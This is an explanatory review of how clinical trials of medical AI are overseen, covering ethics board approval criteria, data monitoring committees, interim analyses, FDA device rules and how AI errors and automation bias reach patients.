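# Oversight of clinical trials of medical AI: risk review, monitoring committees and stopping rules

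## What trials of medical AI test, and who oversees them

A clinical trial of medical AI is a study in which clinicians or patients use an AI system in real care and researchers measure what happens to the patients. The trial tests the AI intervention, which is the system together with the way people use it. Two wards with the same software have different interventions if nurses on one ward act on every warning and nurses on the other ignore most of them.

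Two independent groups do much of the oversight. An institutional review board (IRB), which many countries call a research ethics committee, must approve every trial on patients before it starts and can suspend it later. A data monitoring committee (DMC), also known as a data and safety monitoring board, reviews the results as they accumulate and recommends continuing, changing or stopping the trial, though many trials have no DMC.

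The newest count of such studies, in *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (Rokach, 2026), found 8,532 AI-related entries on the registry ClinicalTrials.gov at the end of April 2026. Most cannot affect a patient, because 3,259 test software on old data and 1,802 are silent trials, which run the system on live patient data without letting its output affect care. A narrower search in the same month, reported in *Trends in AI and Human-AI Interaction in Clinical Trials* (Woolley, Collins and colleagues, 2026), returned 5,828 records, of which 958 did not really use AI. Language models did most of the sorting in both counts, so the totals are approximate.

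### Four kinds of AI intervention

Some medical AI systems use data that a hospital already collects to produce alerts in the patient record. One such system, CONCERN, draws on the fact that nurses check on a patient more often when they are worried. Columbia University's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* describes how the model converts the frequency and timing of those checks into a risk score for the whole care team, updated every hour.

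Some trials test AI that examines scans. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, software gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the women notice no difference because the AI is used only after the examination.

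Chatbots talk to patients directly. Lange, Mardi and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot*, studied jAImes, a German system that answers questions about Parkinson's disease and looks up reference material before replying. They analysed all 2,035 conversations from its first 129 days. Their study can describe how the chatbot behaved, but without a comparison group it cannot show whether users fared better than other patients. Randomised trials of generative AI tend to be small. The review *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* found 73, with a median of 100 participants.

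The fourth kind is an algorithm that adjusts treatment. In an artificial pancreas for diabetes, a sensor measures glucose, an algorithm calculates the insulin dose and a pump delivers it, without anyone approving each change. Rokach counted 184 studies of systems this autonomous, about two thirds of them for glucose control.

### How the trials are built

Researchers judge whether an intervention helps or harms by comparing participants who receive it with a control arm, a group that receives usual care or some other alternative over the same period. In MASAI, the control arm received the standard reading by two radiologists. In a trial of an algorithm that sets the dose of an anaesthetic during surgical abortion, which Rokach singles out as the most autonomous in the registry, experienced anaesthesiologists set the dose in the control arm. The right comparison for a chatbot is less obvious.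 It could be a leaflet, a conversation with a nurse or a different chatbot. A review of that choice, *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials*, is under way.

Randomisation assigns participants to trial arms by chance, to make the arms alike in everything except the intervention. MASAI randomised 105,934 women individually. That works for a mammogram but works badly for an alert, because a nurse who has learned from the alerts on one patient may care differently for the next, whichever arm that patient is in. Researchers therefore often randomise clinicians, wards or whole hospitals, which is called cluster randomisation. The protocol of the CONCERN trial, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, specifies this design. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness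 of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, used a "stepped wedge" version, where all clusters begin without the system and switch to it at staggered times. Patients on one ward resemble each other and share the same staff, so a thousand patients randomised in clusters provide less information than a thousand randomised individually.

The protocol also fixes the outcome the trial will measure. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a cluster-randomised trial in a Thai hospital of an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour rose from 60.1% to 68.4%. This outcome measures what staff did, not whether more patients survived. MASAI measured interval cancers, an outcome closer to harm. These are cancers found between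 screening rounds after a screening that did not detect them. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial met its aim of showing that AI support was not more than 20% worse, since the whole interval lies below 1.20. The interval also includes 1, so the 12% reduction reported in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* is possible but not established.

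Blinding means keeping people unaware of which arm a participant is in. Drug trials do this with dummy pills, but AI trials can seldom do it fully. MASAI, for example, was single-blinded, and a radiologist who sees the software's marks on the screen knows it is in use. This can bias safety data as well as measures of benefit, because a doctor who distrusts the system may report more problems in the AI arm.

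An adverse event is any harmful medical occurrence in a participant during the trial. A serious adverse event is a death, a hospitalisation or something comparably grave, and it counts whether or not the intervention caused it. Working out the cause comes later and can be hard. The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) distinguishes events that can be linked to their cause from a single case, such as certain rare drug reactions, from events that would occur in these patients anyway, such as heart attacks in older people. An effect on the second kind can be detected only by comparing rates between the trial's arms. Many harms from AI are likely to be of the second kind, because a death from sepsis after an alert failed to fire, for example, looks much like any other death from sepsis.

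Researchers can make that comparison before the trial is over, in an interim analysis. They usually do this to look for harm, for benefit clear enough to end the trial early, or for signs that the trial has no realistic chance of success. The protocol may include a stopping rule, which is a criterion for pausing or ending the trial, written before anyone has seen the data.

Medical AI systems can also be locked or adaptive, a distinction with no close parallel in drug trials. Nobody deliberately changes a locked system's behaviour during the trial, while an adaptive system receives updates or keeps learning. Shanmugam, Rajendran and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Trial Design and Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, describe trials in which developers retrain the algorithm partway through, for example to remove a bias. The final figures then combine results from two versions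 and may not accurately describe either. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, call conventional randomised trials ill-suited to clinical AI, partly for this reason. That seems too strong for locked systems, since the sponsor can freeze the version under test, but it has more force when learning is part of the product.

### One trial from protocol to report

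Suppose a company has built a sepsis alert and wants to test it on 40 wards in eight hospitals. The company is the sponsor, the party responsible for the trial. It writes the protocol, which specifies the patients who take part, the software version, the main outcome (here, death within 30 days) and the timing of the interim analyses. It also recruits investigators, the clinicians who will run the trial in each hospital.

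The sponsor also decides whether to have a data monitoring committee (DMC). US rules require one only for certain emergency research without the consent of all participants, but the FDA strongly recommends one where participants are at risk of death or serious illness, as they are here. The sponsor appoints doctors and a statistician who have no other part in the trial and no financial stake in it. The sponsor and the committee agree on a charter that sets out when the committee meets, what data it receives and what it may recommend. Ideally, they do this before the first patient enrols.

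Two other bodies review the plan before the trial starts. The IRB reads the protocol and decides whether the risks are as low as they can be and reasonable in relation to the expected benefits. It should also ask whether there is a DMC and who sits on it. The regulator's role depends on the product, because some categories of device are exempt from parts of the rules on investigational devices. Where FDA reviews the protocol, it may also ask for the DMC's charter.

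Once the trial starts, each party sees different information. Investigators see their own patients and know whether their own ward has the alert. They report serious adverse events to the sponsor. The sponsor sees the total numbers of patients and deaths across the trial, and how complete the records are. The IRB receives significant new information from investigators or the sponsor, but generally no results by arm. FDA learns of particular events, such as a serious and unanticipated harm that the device appears to have caused. The sponsor must investigate such a harm and report the outcome to the IRBs within ten working days of first learning of the harm.

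The first interim analysis is due after 9,000 patients, half in each arm. The sponsor knows the total number of deaths, 210, which is roughly what the protocol predicted and gives no reason for concern. A statistician whom the sponsor keeps out of the running of the trial breaks that total down by arm for the DMC. The wards with the alert had 116 deaths and the wards without it had 94.

The committee discusses the gap in a closed session. It could be due to chance, particularly with patients grouped in wards, or to nurses who have begun to wait for the alert before they call a doctor. In this example, the DMC decides that the evidence is too weak to act on and schedules an extra meeting in three months. Its report to the sponsor can be a single sentence saying that the trial should continue as designed, which is the most frequent recommendation, according to FDA. Three months later the gap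 has narrowed, and the trial continues.

If the gap had widened, the DMC could have recommended pausing enrolment until someone had explained it, or ending the trial. It would have given the sponsor its reasons and only the data needed for a decision. The sponsor makes that decision because a DMC cannot stop a trial itself, although a sponsor who overrides one takes a considerable risk. An IRB can suspend approval on its own authority at the hospitals it oversees, but it can act only on the information it has. Protocol changes normally need IRB approval first, but a sponsor who learns of an imminent danger to participants should act at once.

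After the last patient completes 30 days of follow-up, the sponsor and investigators see the results by arm for the first time and write the final report. The FDA may then request the data monitoring committee's meeting minutes and the data used in each interim analysis.

### Why only the DMC sees results by arm

People who know how a trial is going tend to change it, often without meaning to. An investigator who hears that the alert arm is doing badly may stop enrolling the sickest patients. A sponsor who sees one outcome lagging may find reasons to prefer another. Early differences are unstable, so these people would often be reacting to noise. In a trial of AI, staff who hear that the software is performing well will also rely on it more, which changes the intervention being tested, because their reliance is part of it. FDA restricts access to interim comparative results even where everyone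 on a ward can see which arm they are in, and it treats results labelled only "A" and "B" as unblinded.

The MASAI team departed from this practice in 2023 by publishing interim safety results when enrolment had ended but follow-up for interval cancers was still under way.

DMCs have existed since the early 1960s, at first mainly in large government-funded trials of treatments for life-threatening disease. In 1967 an advisory group to the US National Heart Institute proposed a formal committee because the people running a trial could not be fully objective about its interim results. Industry adopted the practice more widely in the 1990s. If a harm shows only as a difference in rates between the trial's groups, the DMC is normally the only body that can notice it, and a trial without a DMC may have nobody who can.

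### What is missing at the start

The members of a DMC for a drug trial usually begin with some idea of which harms to look for. Laboratory and animal studies have suggested which organs the drug may damage, and small early trials have shown the dose at which side effects begin. Such knowledge let the monitors of a large trial of hormone replacement therapy plan to watch for breast cancer.

An AI system commonly enters a trial with figures for its sensitivity (the share of true cases it catches), its specificity (the share of healthy people it correctly clears) and similar measures, mostly from old records. Shanmugam and colleagues describe simulation on recorded data as a stage that may come before clinical testing. These figures measure how often the system is wrong, but not which patients are affected by the errors, what clinicians do with a wrong output, or how badly a patient fares as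 a result. For example, two hospitals might use an alert that misses one case of sepsis in ten. In one, nurses still make their usual rounds and may catch the missed patient within the hour. In the other, nurses have come to depend on the alert, and the same miss can be fatal. A silent trial would not reveal this difference, because nobody on the wards sees the output.

Earlier human trials do little to fill the gap. *Development Pipeline and Geographic Representation of Trials* (Serra-Burriel, Locher and Vokinger, 2023) reports that most AI devices reach the market without one. Where trials do take place, researchers often do not look for harm systematically. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a systematic review, found that only two of its 11 studies had planned structured monitoring of adverse events, mainly through patient-reported side effects or standard questionnaires.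 None recorded how often clinicians followed or overrode the system's advice. The review found no severe adverse event attributable to the AI, but this is weak reassurance because few of the studies had a method for finding one.

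## Deciding before enrolment whether the risks are reasonable

An IRB must decide whether patients may enter a trial while much of this evidence is still missing. US law has no separate test for AI, so the IRB applies the same criteria it would apply to a drug or a surgical technique. Those criteria depend on someone being able to describe the risks.

### The legal test

Two sets of US rules may apply to a trial. The Common Rule covers research that a federal department conducts or funds, while FDA's rules cover clinical investigations of the products it regulates, whoever pays for them. A federally funded trial of a medical device falls under both, but their approval criteria (45 CFR 46.111 and 21 CFR 56.111) are almost identical. The Common Rule's text is in *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). A trial must meet every criterion,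 and clauses (a)(1), (a)(2) and (a)(6) deal with physical risk.

Clause (a)(1) requires investigators to minimise risks by using procedures that fit a sound research design and do not expose participants to risk unnecessarily. Where appropriate, they should use procedures that the patients are already undergoing, such as blood tests ordered by their doctor. Sound design matters here because a trial that cannot answer its research question puts participants at risk needlessly.

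Under clause (a)(2), the risks must be "reasonable in relation to anticipated benefits, if any, to subjects" and to the importance of the knowledge the trial can be expected to produce. The clause sets no numerical threshold. The words "if any" allow a trial that offers its participants no benefit, provided the knowledge is important enough. The IRB counts only the risks and benefits of the research itself, leaving out those of treatment the patients would receive anyway and the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge.

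Clause (a)(6) requires, "when appropriate", adequate provision for monitoring the data to keep participants safe. It does not mention a data monitoring committee, so in a small trial the IRB may accept a doctor who reviews the records every week.

The IRB must also decide whether the trial involves more than minimal risk. Minimal risk means that the probability and magnitude of the harm "anticipated in the research" are no greater than people encounter in daily life or in routine examinations. A single experienced reviewer can approve a minimal-risk study if it falls into a category on a government list, and the IRB may be able to waive consent. This definition is weak for AI because it depends on what harm the IRB anticipates. An IRB that has received no list of failure modes may anticipate very little harm and so give a poorly understood system the lightest review.

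The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of research ethics, sets a condition that the US criteria do not. Under the 2024 revision, researchers may not begin a study unless they are confident that they have adequately assessed the risks and can manage them satisfactorily. The Declaration is not itself law, but many ethics committees and journals follow it.

Article 62 of the EU Medical Device Regulation governs trials that manufacturers run to show that a device meets EU requirements. The anticipated benefits to participants or to public health must justify the foreseeable risks, and the sponsor must keep checking that they do. The trial plan must set a risk threshold, whereas an American IRB can approve a protocol without one. Apart from the aspects under study, the device must already meet the EU's general safety and performance requirements, so more of the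 testing has to happen before the first patient enrols. Like the US rules, Article 62 deals with foreseeable risks and gives no method for weighing unforeseeable ones.

### Applying the test to a chatbot

A hypothetical trial enrols 400 patients who are going home after hospital treatment for heart failure. For three months, half can ask a chatbot on their phones about symptoms and medicines, and no clinician reads its replies before the patient does. The other half receive a leaflet. Both groups can ring the hospital's nurse line. The chatbot is a locked system.

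An IRB might begin with the *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025). The MRCT Center, a Harvard-affiliated group that works on the conduct of trials, wrote it with WCG, a company that runs IRBs. Reviewers work through seven questions. The first three are whether the project is research, whether it involves human participants and whether the AI is the intervention rather than an office tool. The next two are what the protocol discloses about the system's origin, intended use and validation, and whether anyone has analysed the system's risks. The last two are whether the study is exempt from the rules and whether it exceeds minimal risk. The chatbot trial is not exempt, and wrong advice about heart failure can kill, so the full board has to review it. The framework also has prompts on human oversight, staff training and whether the system is locked. It sets no standard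 for how much validation is enough, and the MRCT Center acknowledges that IRBs may not get complete information about proprietary systems.

Huang (2026), in *IRB Review of AI in Medical Research*, proposes a simpler test, writing as an Emory University reviewer rather than stating university policy. The IRB should consider an AI problem if it affects participants and could change what the IRB requires or decides. Mislabelling old scans is a scientific problem, but a chatbot that invents advice about a patient's cancer is a safety problem. Huang recommends review by an AI expert whenever participants talk to a generative system without a fixed script.

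The IRB next has to separate the risks that the trial adds from those that patients would face without it, such as heart failure itself and the side effects of drugs they would take anyway. The chatbot might give bad advice, such as telling a patient with worsening breathlessness to wait until morning or sending a patient with a harmless symptom to the emergency department. Patients with a chatbot may also stop ringing the nurse. That could do harm even if every reply were correct, because a nurse may notice over the phone that the caller is short of breath.

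Ordinary care is hard to define because some patients in the leaflet arm will ask a general chatbot about their health. The Petrie-Flom Center (2026), a health law centre at Harvard, notes that OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT users routinely do this. The trial's chatbot may add little risk, or even reduce it, if patients use it instead of a general one, but it may add a good deal if they use it instead of calling the nurse. The investigators could survey similar patients beforehand to find out which it would replace. A survey is inexpensive and exposes nobody to the risks of the trial.

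The chatbot's possible benefits are quick answers at night and, as a result, earlier treatment. Researchers can easily demonstrate the speed in advance, but earlier treatment is a guess until someone runs a trial. The knowledge gained also counts as a benefit, in proportion to how much the trial can find out, but payment for taking part does not. With 200 patients in each arm, this trial could probably measure whether people understood their medicines better. It is far too small to show an effect on deaths, so the IRB should not count knowledge about survival as a benefit.

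In this example, the IRB could reasonably ask for changes under clause (a)(1) before it weighs risks against benefits under (a)(2). If the software passes every mention of breathlessness or chest pain straight to a nurse, the worst risk is smaller and the researchers can still answer the trial's main question.

### Evidence in place of animal and dose-finding studies

Reviewers cannot use animal studies to learn how a chatbot will behave or dose-finding studies to establish a safe amount of advice, but several other methods can supply part of the missing evidence.

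Retrospective validation means running the system on past cases in which the outcome is known. For the chatbot, the investigators could run it on old messages to the nurse line and have cardiologists grade its replies without knowing who or what wrote them. This gives an error rate on real questions without putting anyone at risk. Public test questions are less trustworthy because a language model may have been trained on them. The main limitation is that past patients cannot react to new replies, so the method measures the quality of the advice but not its effect.

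A silent trial, in which the system runs on current patients' data but staff do not see its output, can expose problems that tests on old records do not reveal, such as missing data or a change in the patient population. This method works well for alerts but poorly for chatbots. A chatbot can draft a reply to a patient's first message, but the patient then responds to the nurse instead, so the trial cannot show what would have gone wrong later in a conversation with the chatbot.

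Simulated patients fill some of that gap. Actors, or other software, hold whole conversations with the chatbot, and the investigators can include emergencies that would be rare in real life. If the chatbot gives no dangerous reply in 300 simulated conversations about urgent symptoms, the true rate could still be one in 100, because at that rate about one set of 300 in 20 would contain no dangerous reply by chance. A patient who had ten such conversations would then have a nearly 10% chance of receiving at least one dangerous reply. To reduce that chance below 1% with the same confidence, the investigators would need about 3,000 conversations without a dangerous reply. Even this assumes that actors describe symptoms the way frightened patients do, and it doesn't test what happens when patients go home and act on the advice.

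Engineers developed failure mode and effects analysis for machinery. A team goes through each step in the use of the system and lists how it could fail and what would happen as a result. In the common version, the team scores each failure mode from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the scores to set priorities. The list is usually more useful than the multiplied scores, which can rank very different failures equally. A reassuring reply to a patient in danger might score 10 for severity, 2 for frequency and 9 for detection, for a total of 180. A link to an outdated leaflet might score 2, 9 and 10, which gives the same total even though it is clearly less urgent. The frequency scores for a new AI system are mostly guesses, and the team cannot list a failure that no member has thought of.

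FDA is considering a similar sequence for products on their way to market. Its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (August 2026) is a discussion paper, not guidance or a change in policy. In FDA's sequence, which is modelled loosely on how doctors train and qualify, the developer would first test the device on benchmarks and then confirm the results under clinical conditions. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the confirmation has five possible steps of increasing rigour: retrospective evaluation, a silent trial, conversations with trained actors, clinicians' judgements of real cases and a prospective study. Not every device would need the last step. An IRB can use the sequence as a list of what a sponsor could have done before asking to enrol patients.

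These preliminary studies can need IRB approval too. NIH's *Research Involving Super Intelligence* explains that under FDA's rules even de-identified data may count as a human subject, so work on a model that predicts disease can require review from the training stage onwards. (The title follows Executive Order 14434, under which US agencies now write "super intelligence", or SI, where they used to write AI.)

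### Whether an unmeasured risk can be reasonable

If the sponsor has done all this and still cannot say how often the chatbot will harm a real patient, people who think about research ethics can reach opposite conclusions about whether the risks are reasonable.

One view is that the IRB must refuse a trial if nobody can estimate its risks. Clause (a)(2) calls for a comparison, which the IRB cannot make without such an estimate, so calling the risks reasonable would only express confidence in the sponsor. The Helsinki condition that researchers must have adequately assessed the risks also supports refusal. The Common Rule provides for consent forms to mention risks that are "currently unforeseeable", but that gives patients very little to base a decision on.

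Those who disagree point out that IRBs approve first trials of new drugs without knowing the probability of serious harm in humans. That probability comes from trials, so a rule that demanded it beforehand would prevent anyone from learning it. They think the IRB should focus on what it can control, by limiting the number of people exposed, requiring a clinician to watch, and favouring trials whose possible harms are reversible. Enrolling patients in stages is the usual way to combine these protections. The Declaration of Helsinki also supports this view, because it requires that researchers can manage the risks satisfactorily.

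The details of exposure matter, as a 2006 drug trial in London showed. Doctors gave an experimental antibody, TGN1412, to six healthy volunteers minutes apart. Animal studies had shown no sign of danger, but all six developed organ failure. Waiting a day after the first volunteer would probably have spared the other five.

The disagreement is largely about how much the safeguards protect each individual. A limit of 20 patients reduces the number of people who can be hurt, but it does not protect the twentieth patient unless someone has learned from the first 19. Monitoring protects an individual only if somebody sees the error before it does damage, and whether the harm can be reversed depends on the error. A nurse who reads the day's conversations each evening can correct bad advice about salt, but will be too late to help a patient who died in the afternoon after the chatbot reassured them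 at noon.

The second view therefore seems right for harms that develop slowly enough for someone to step in, and an IRB can approve such a trial without a good estimate of how often they occur. Safeguards do not replace an estimate when harms are fast and irreversible. For these, the IRB needs either a credible upper limit on the error rate, which is less demanding than an exact figure, or a design that keeps the chatbot away from situations where such harms could occur.

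FDA faces a similar choice when it decides what may be sold. Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares submissions to FDA, quotes the discussion paper on whether the agency should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative device in return for more monitoring once it is on the market. Innolitics favours this because, it argues, monitoring catches failures that no earlier study could have predicted. Monitoring does catch such failures, but many only after a patient has encountered them. *GenAI*, from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the paper drew more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice.

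### Equipoise and the choice of control arm

Equipoise is uncertainty about which arm of a trial is better for the patients. Individual doctors often have a preference, so in 1987 the philosopher Benjamin Freedman proposed a standard based on uncertainty in the expert community as a whole, which he called clinical equipoise. The US criteria do not mention it, but an IRB can consider it under clause (a)(2). If experts already agree that one arm is worse, the knowledge gained from the trial cannot easily justify the risk to patients in that arm.

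For the chatbot, equipoise depends on what it replaces. Experts could well disagree about whether a chatbot plus a nurse line is better than a leaflet plus a nurse line. If the chatbot replaced the nurse line, many would expect patients to be worse off, and the sponsor would need strong preliminary results to make the question open.

Experts may be uncertain about a medical AI product because good evidence points both ways or because there is hardly any evidence. If the second kind of uncertainty counted as equipoise, a sponsor could create it by not testing its product, and the least-studied products would be the easiest to put into a trial. It makes more sense to require some positive reason to think that the new arm could be at least as good as the old one. Even then, equipoise does not limit the size of the risk, because both arms can be equally dangerous.

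### Harms that the IRB may not count

The exclusion of long-range effects matters more for AI than for most treatments. If the heart failure trial succeeds, the hospital might close its nurse line, and patients who cannot use a smartphone would be worse off. An IRB should not count this as a risk of the trial, because it would be an effect of applying the knowledge gained. But if the chatbot gives worse advice to participants with limited English, the IRB must count that, because it is a risk to people in the trial.

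*IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022), from the federal advisory committee on research protections (SACHRP), criticises the exclusion as one-sided. Both the benefits and the harms of AI research may reach everyone, but for people outside the study, an IRB may weigh only the benefits. SACHRP expected clause (a)(2) to give little protection in AI research, because most IRBs would classify the work as minimal risk and would read the exclusion as covering harm to groups, such as profiling or entrenching existing bias. It concluded that much AI research is "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective" of participants.

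SACHRP was thinking mainly of research on large datasets, which doesn't change how any patient is treated. Its prediction about minimal risk therefore does not apply to a chatbot that advises people with heart failure. The complaint that the review is one-sided still applies, because the IRB counts what future patients may gain from this trial and ignores what they may lose.

There is still a case for excluding the later use of a trial's results from IRB review. IRB members are not especially able to predict how hospitals will use a result, and without the exclusion they could block a sound trial because they disliked the policy it might lead to. A trial that finds harm can also prevent a bad policy. Rahimzadeh, Jaffe and Spector-Bagdady point out in *Institutional Review Board Approval* that IRBs may interpret the exclusion differently, and that some scholars would give the wider questions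 to another body. They suggest that investigators assess the risks to society themselves and commit to reducing them, though the approval criteria don't require this.

### FDA's significant-risk decision

If the AI system is an investigational device, somebody must also decide whether it poses a significant risk, which determines whether FDA reviews the protocol before the trial starts. Under FDA's device rules (21 CFR part 812), a significant-risk device is broadly one that could seriously harm a participant's health, safety or welfare. One category the rules list is devices that have this potential and are substantially important in diagnosis or treatment.

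The sponsor first judges whether the device poses a significant risk and explains that judgement to the IRB, which can disagree. FDA can overrule either. For a significant-risk device, the sponsor must apply to FDA for an investigational device exemption, and the trial needs approval from both FDA and the IRB. Other investigational devices are subject to lighter rules, and the sponsor can usually begin with the IRB's approval alone. Some diagnostic products are exempt from most of these rules, for instance where the test is non-invasive and doctors confirm its result by an established method.

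This decision is separate from the one about minimal risk. A trial can exceed minimal risk, and so need the full board, even if its device does not pose significant risk. Benefits also don't count in the significant-risk decision, so a chatbot that might save many lives is still a significant-risk device if its errors could seriously injure someone. The heart failure chatbot is therefore probably a significant-risk device, though a sponsor could argue that the nurse line makes serious harm unlikely.

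A grid in FDA's discussion paper could help with such arguments, although FDA did not design it for trials. One axis is how far the software directs or takes action, and the other is how serious the consequences are if someone relies on a wrong output. Innolitics reports that advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high even though it is only information, and that a line telling the user to consult a doctor does not make it less directive. Software for patients may rank higher still, since patients cannot check the answer. Engineers usually define the risk of a medical device as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Because the grid has no axis for probability, it can be used when nobody knows the probability, but extensive testing would not move a product to a lower-risk square.

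### When the test does not apply

Some projects expose patients to an untested AI system without meeting the legal definition of research. The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. The MRCT Center notes that a project to improve a hospital's own processes is usually outside this definition, unless the hospital means to apply the lessons more widely. A hospital could therefore give a chatbot to all its heart failure patients and count the readmissions without consulting an IRB. If it instead gave the chatbot to a random half of those patients and planned to publish the results, it would need IRB approval, even though it would expose fewer people and learn more.

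FDA's definition of a clinical investigation does not depend on whether a project seeks generalisable knowledge, so calling the project "quality improvement" does not exempt an unapproved device from FDA's rules. The widest gap in oversight is for software that is not a device. If a private company tests such software with its own money, the study may fall outside both FDA's rules and the Common Rule, although many universities and hospitals require IRB review of all their research.

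Whether software is a device can decide whether an IRB reviews the trial at all. Since 2016, US law has excluded software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a device if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images, signals or patterns of measurements. It must work with ordinary medical information about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines. It must support a health professional, and that professional must be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently.

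FDA issued its current interpretation, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), in January 2026. It replaced 2022 guidance that critics had attacked for adding conditions not in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, remark that it was unusual for FDA not to seek public comment, since the changes were more than minor.

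The main relaxation concerns software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. Such software still fails the third criterion and is legally a device, but FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The agency's presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026) gives examples that illustrate these distinctions.

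| Software | FDA's position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tells a doctor that a cancer patient fits a drug's approved labelling | Not a device | Meets all four criteria |
| Predicts future heart disease from blood pressure, smoking and similar data | Device, but FDA does not enforce the requirements | Gives one output, and only one is clinically appropriate |
| Makes the same prediction for the next 24 hours | Device | Too urgent for independent review |
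| Detects sepsis from the patient's data and alerts staff | Device | Gives a specific diagnosis in an emergency |
| Calculates an insulin dose for a patient with diabetes | Device | Not meant for a health professional, and urgent |

The sepsis alert on 40 wards is therefore a device, and FDA's rules apply to its trial whoever funds it. Urgency matters because people under time pressure are more likely to follow a suggestion without checking it. The second example in the table is less clear. If FDA is as restrained about trials as it is about sales, federal rules might not require IRB review when a hospital tests such a predictor with its own money.

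A chatbot for patients does not qualify for the exclusion, because it does not support a health professional. It still may not be a device, since the law separately excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle without reference to disease. Whether it is one depends largely on what the developer says the product is for. The Petrie-Flom Center argues that FDA leaves health chatbots unregulated and that ChatGPT Health lacks real safeguards. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) finds that the August paper leaves open which generative functions are devices, and warns that formal policy could take years.

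Developers take different regulatory routes. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the company UpDoc announced in June 2026 that FDA had cleared its product, which UpDoc describes as the first medical device software in which a large language model talks to patients. The trade publication MedTech Dive describes an FDA pilot called TEMPO, in which companies collect data from real use without first obtaining marketing authorisation. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice to provide cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone.

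## How AI systems fail and how trials count the failures

Many of the safeguards that an IRB can ask for depend on somebody noticing when the AI system goes wrong. Errors are hard to notice because a wrong output harms a patient only if somebody sees it, believes it and acts on it, and the action itself is harmful. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) traces this sequence through five stages, from a weakness in the data or design to the harm. It helps to treat the display as a separate stage, which gives six: input data, model output, display, human response, treatment and outcome.

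### From a fault to an injured patient

In April 2020 the University of Michigan Hospital switched off a widely used sepsis alert because it was raising false alarms. The pandemic had changed the hospital's patients, and with them the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) describes this as an extreme case of dataset shift, a mismatch between the data used to develop a system and the data it receives in use. The cause can be a change in technology, in the patients and setting, or in behaviour. For example, a routine update to the record software can redefine a variable without anyone noticing, and a city hospital that takes over rural practices acquires a different population. According to *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues,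 2022), locking a system keeps out harmful updates but does not stop its performance from declining as the hospital changes.

Output errors differ by type of system. An alert can fail to fire, an image reader can mark healthy tissue, and a language model can make a statement that its sources do not support. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied CORA, an assistant that answers dermatology questions and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Physicians who checked the citations judged that about four in ten did not support the answer. For a fifth of the questions, no citation supported the answer. CORA was right on 65.8% of those questions, compared with 92.9% of the rest.

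Displaying citations can make a wrong answer more dangerous. In the same experiment, 46 physicians answered questions alone, then saw CORA's answer with its citations and could change their minds. In 48 cases the physician had been right and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept the correct answer in only 8 of the 23 cases where they thought a citation supported CORA, compared with 23 of the 25 where they thought none did. These numbers are small. The experiment also didn't randomise the citations, so physicians who already found an answer persuasive may have judged its citations more generously. Overall CORA helped, since physicians corrected 110 wrong answers after seeing its advice and abandoned 23 right ones.

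Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

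Training in AI does not remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. All of them could consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six written cases, but for half the doctors, the recommendations on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Nobody had to use the recommendations, yet the errors lowered diagnostic accuracy by 14 percentage points.

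Both experiments used planted errors at a high rate, so they cannot show how often the bias affects real care. A trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, found no sign that doctors were adopting the chatbot's assessments wholesale. The researchers tried to tell from the clinical notes which doctors had received the chatbot's help and did little better than chance. Comparing notes in bulk could still miss a few serious mistakes.

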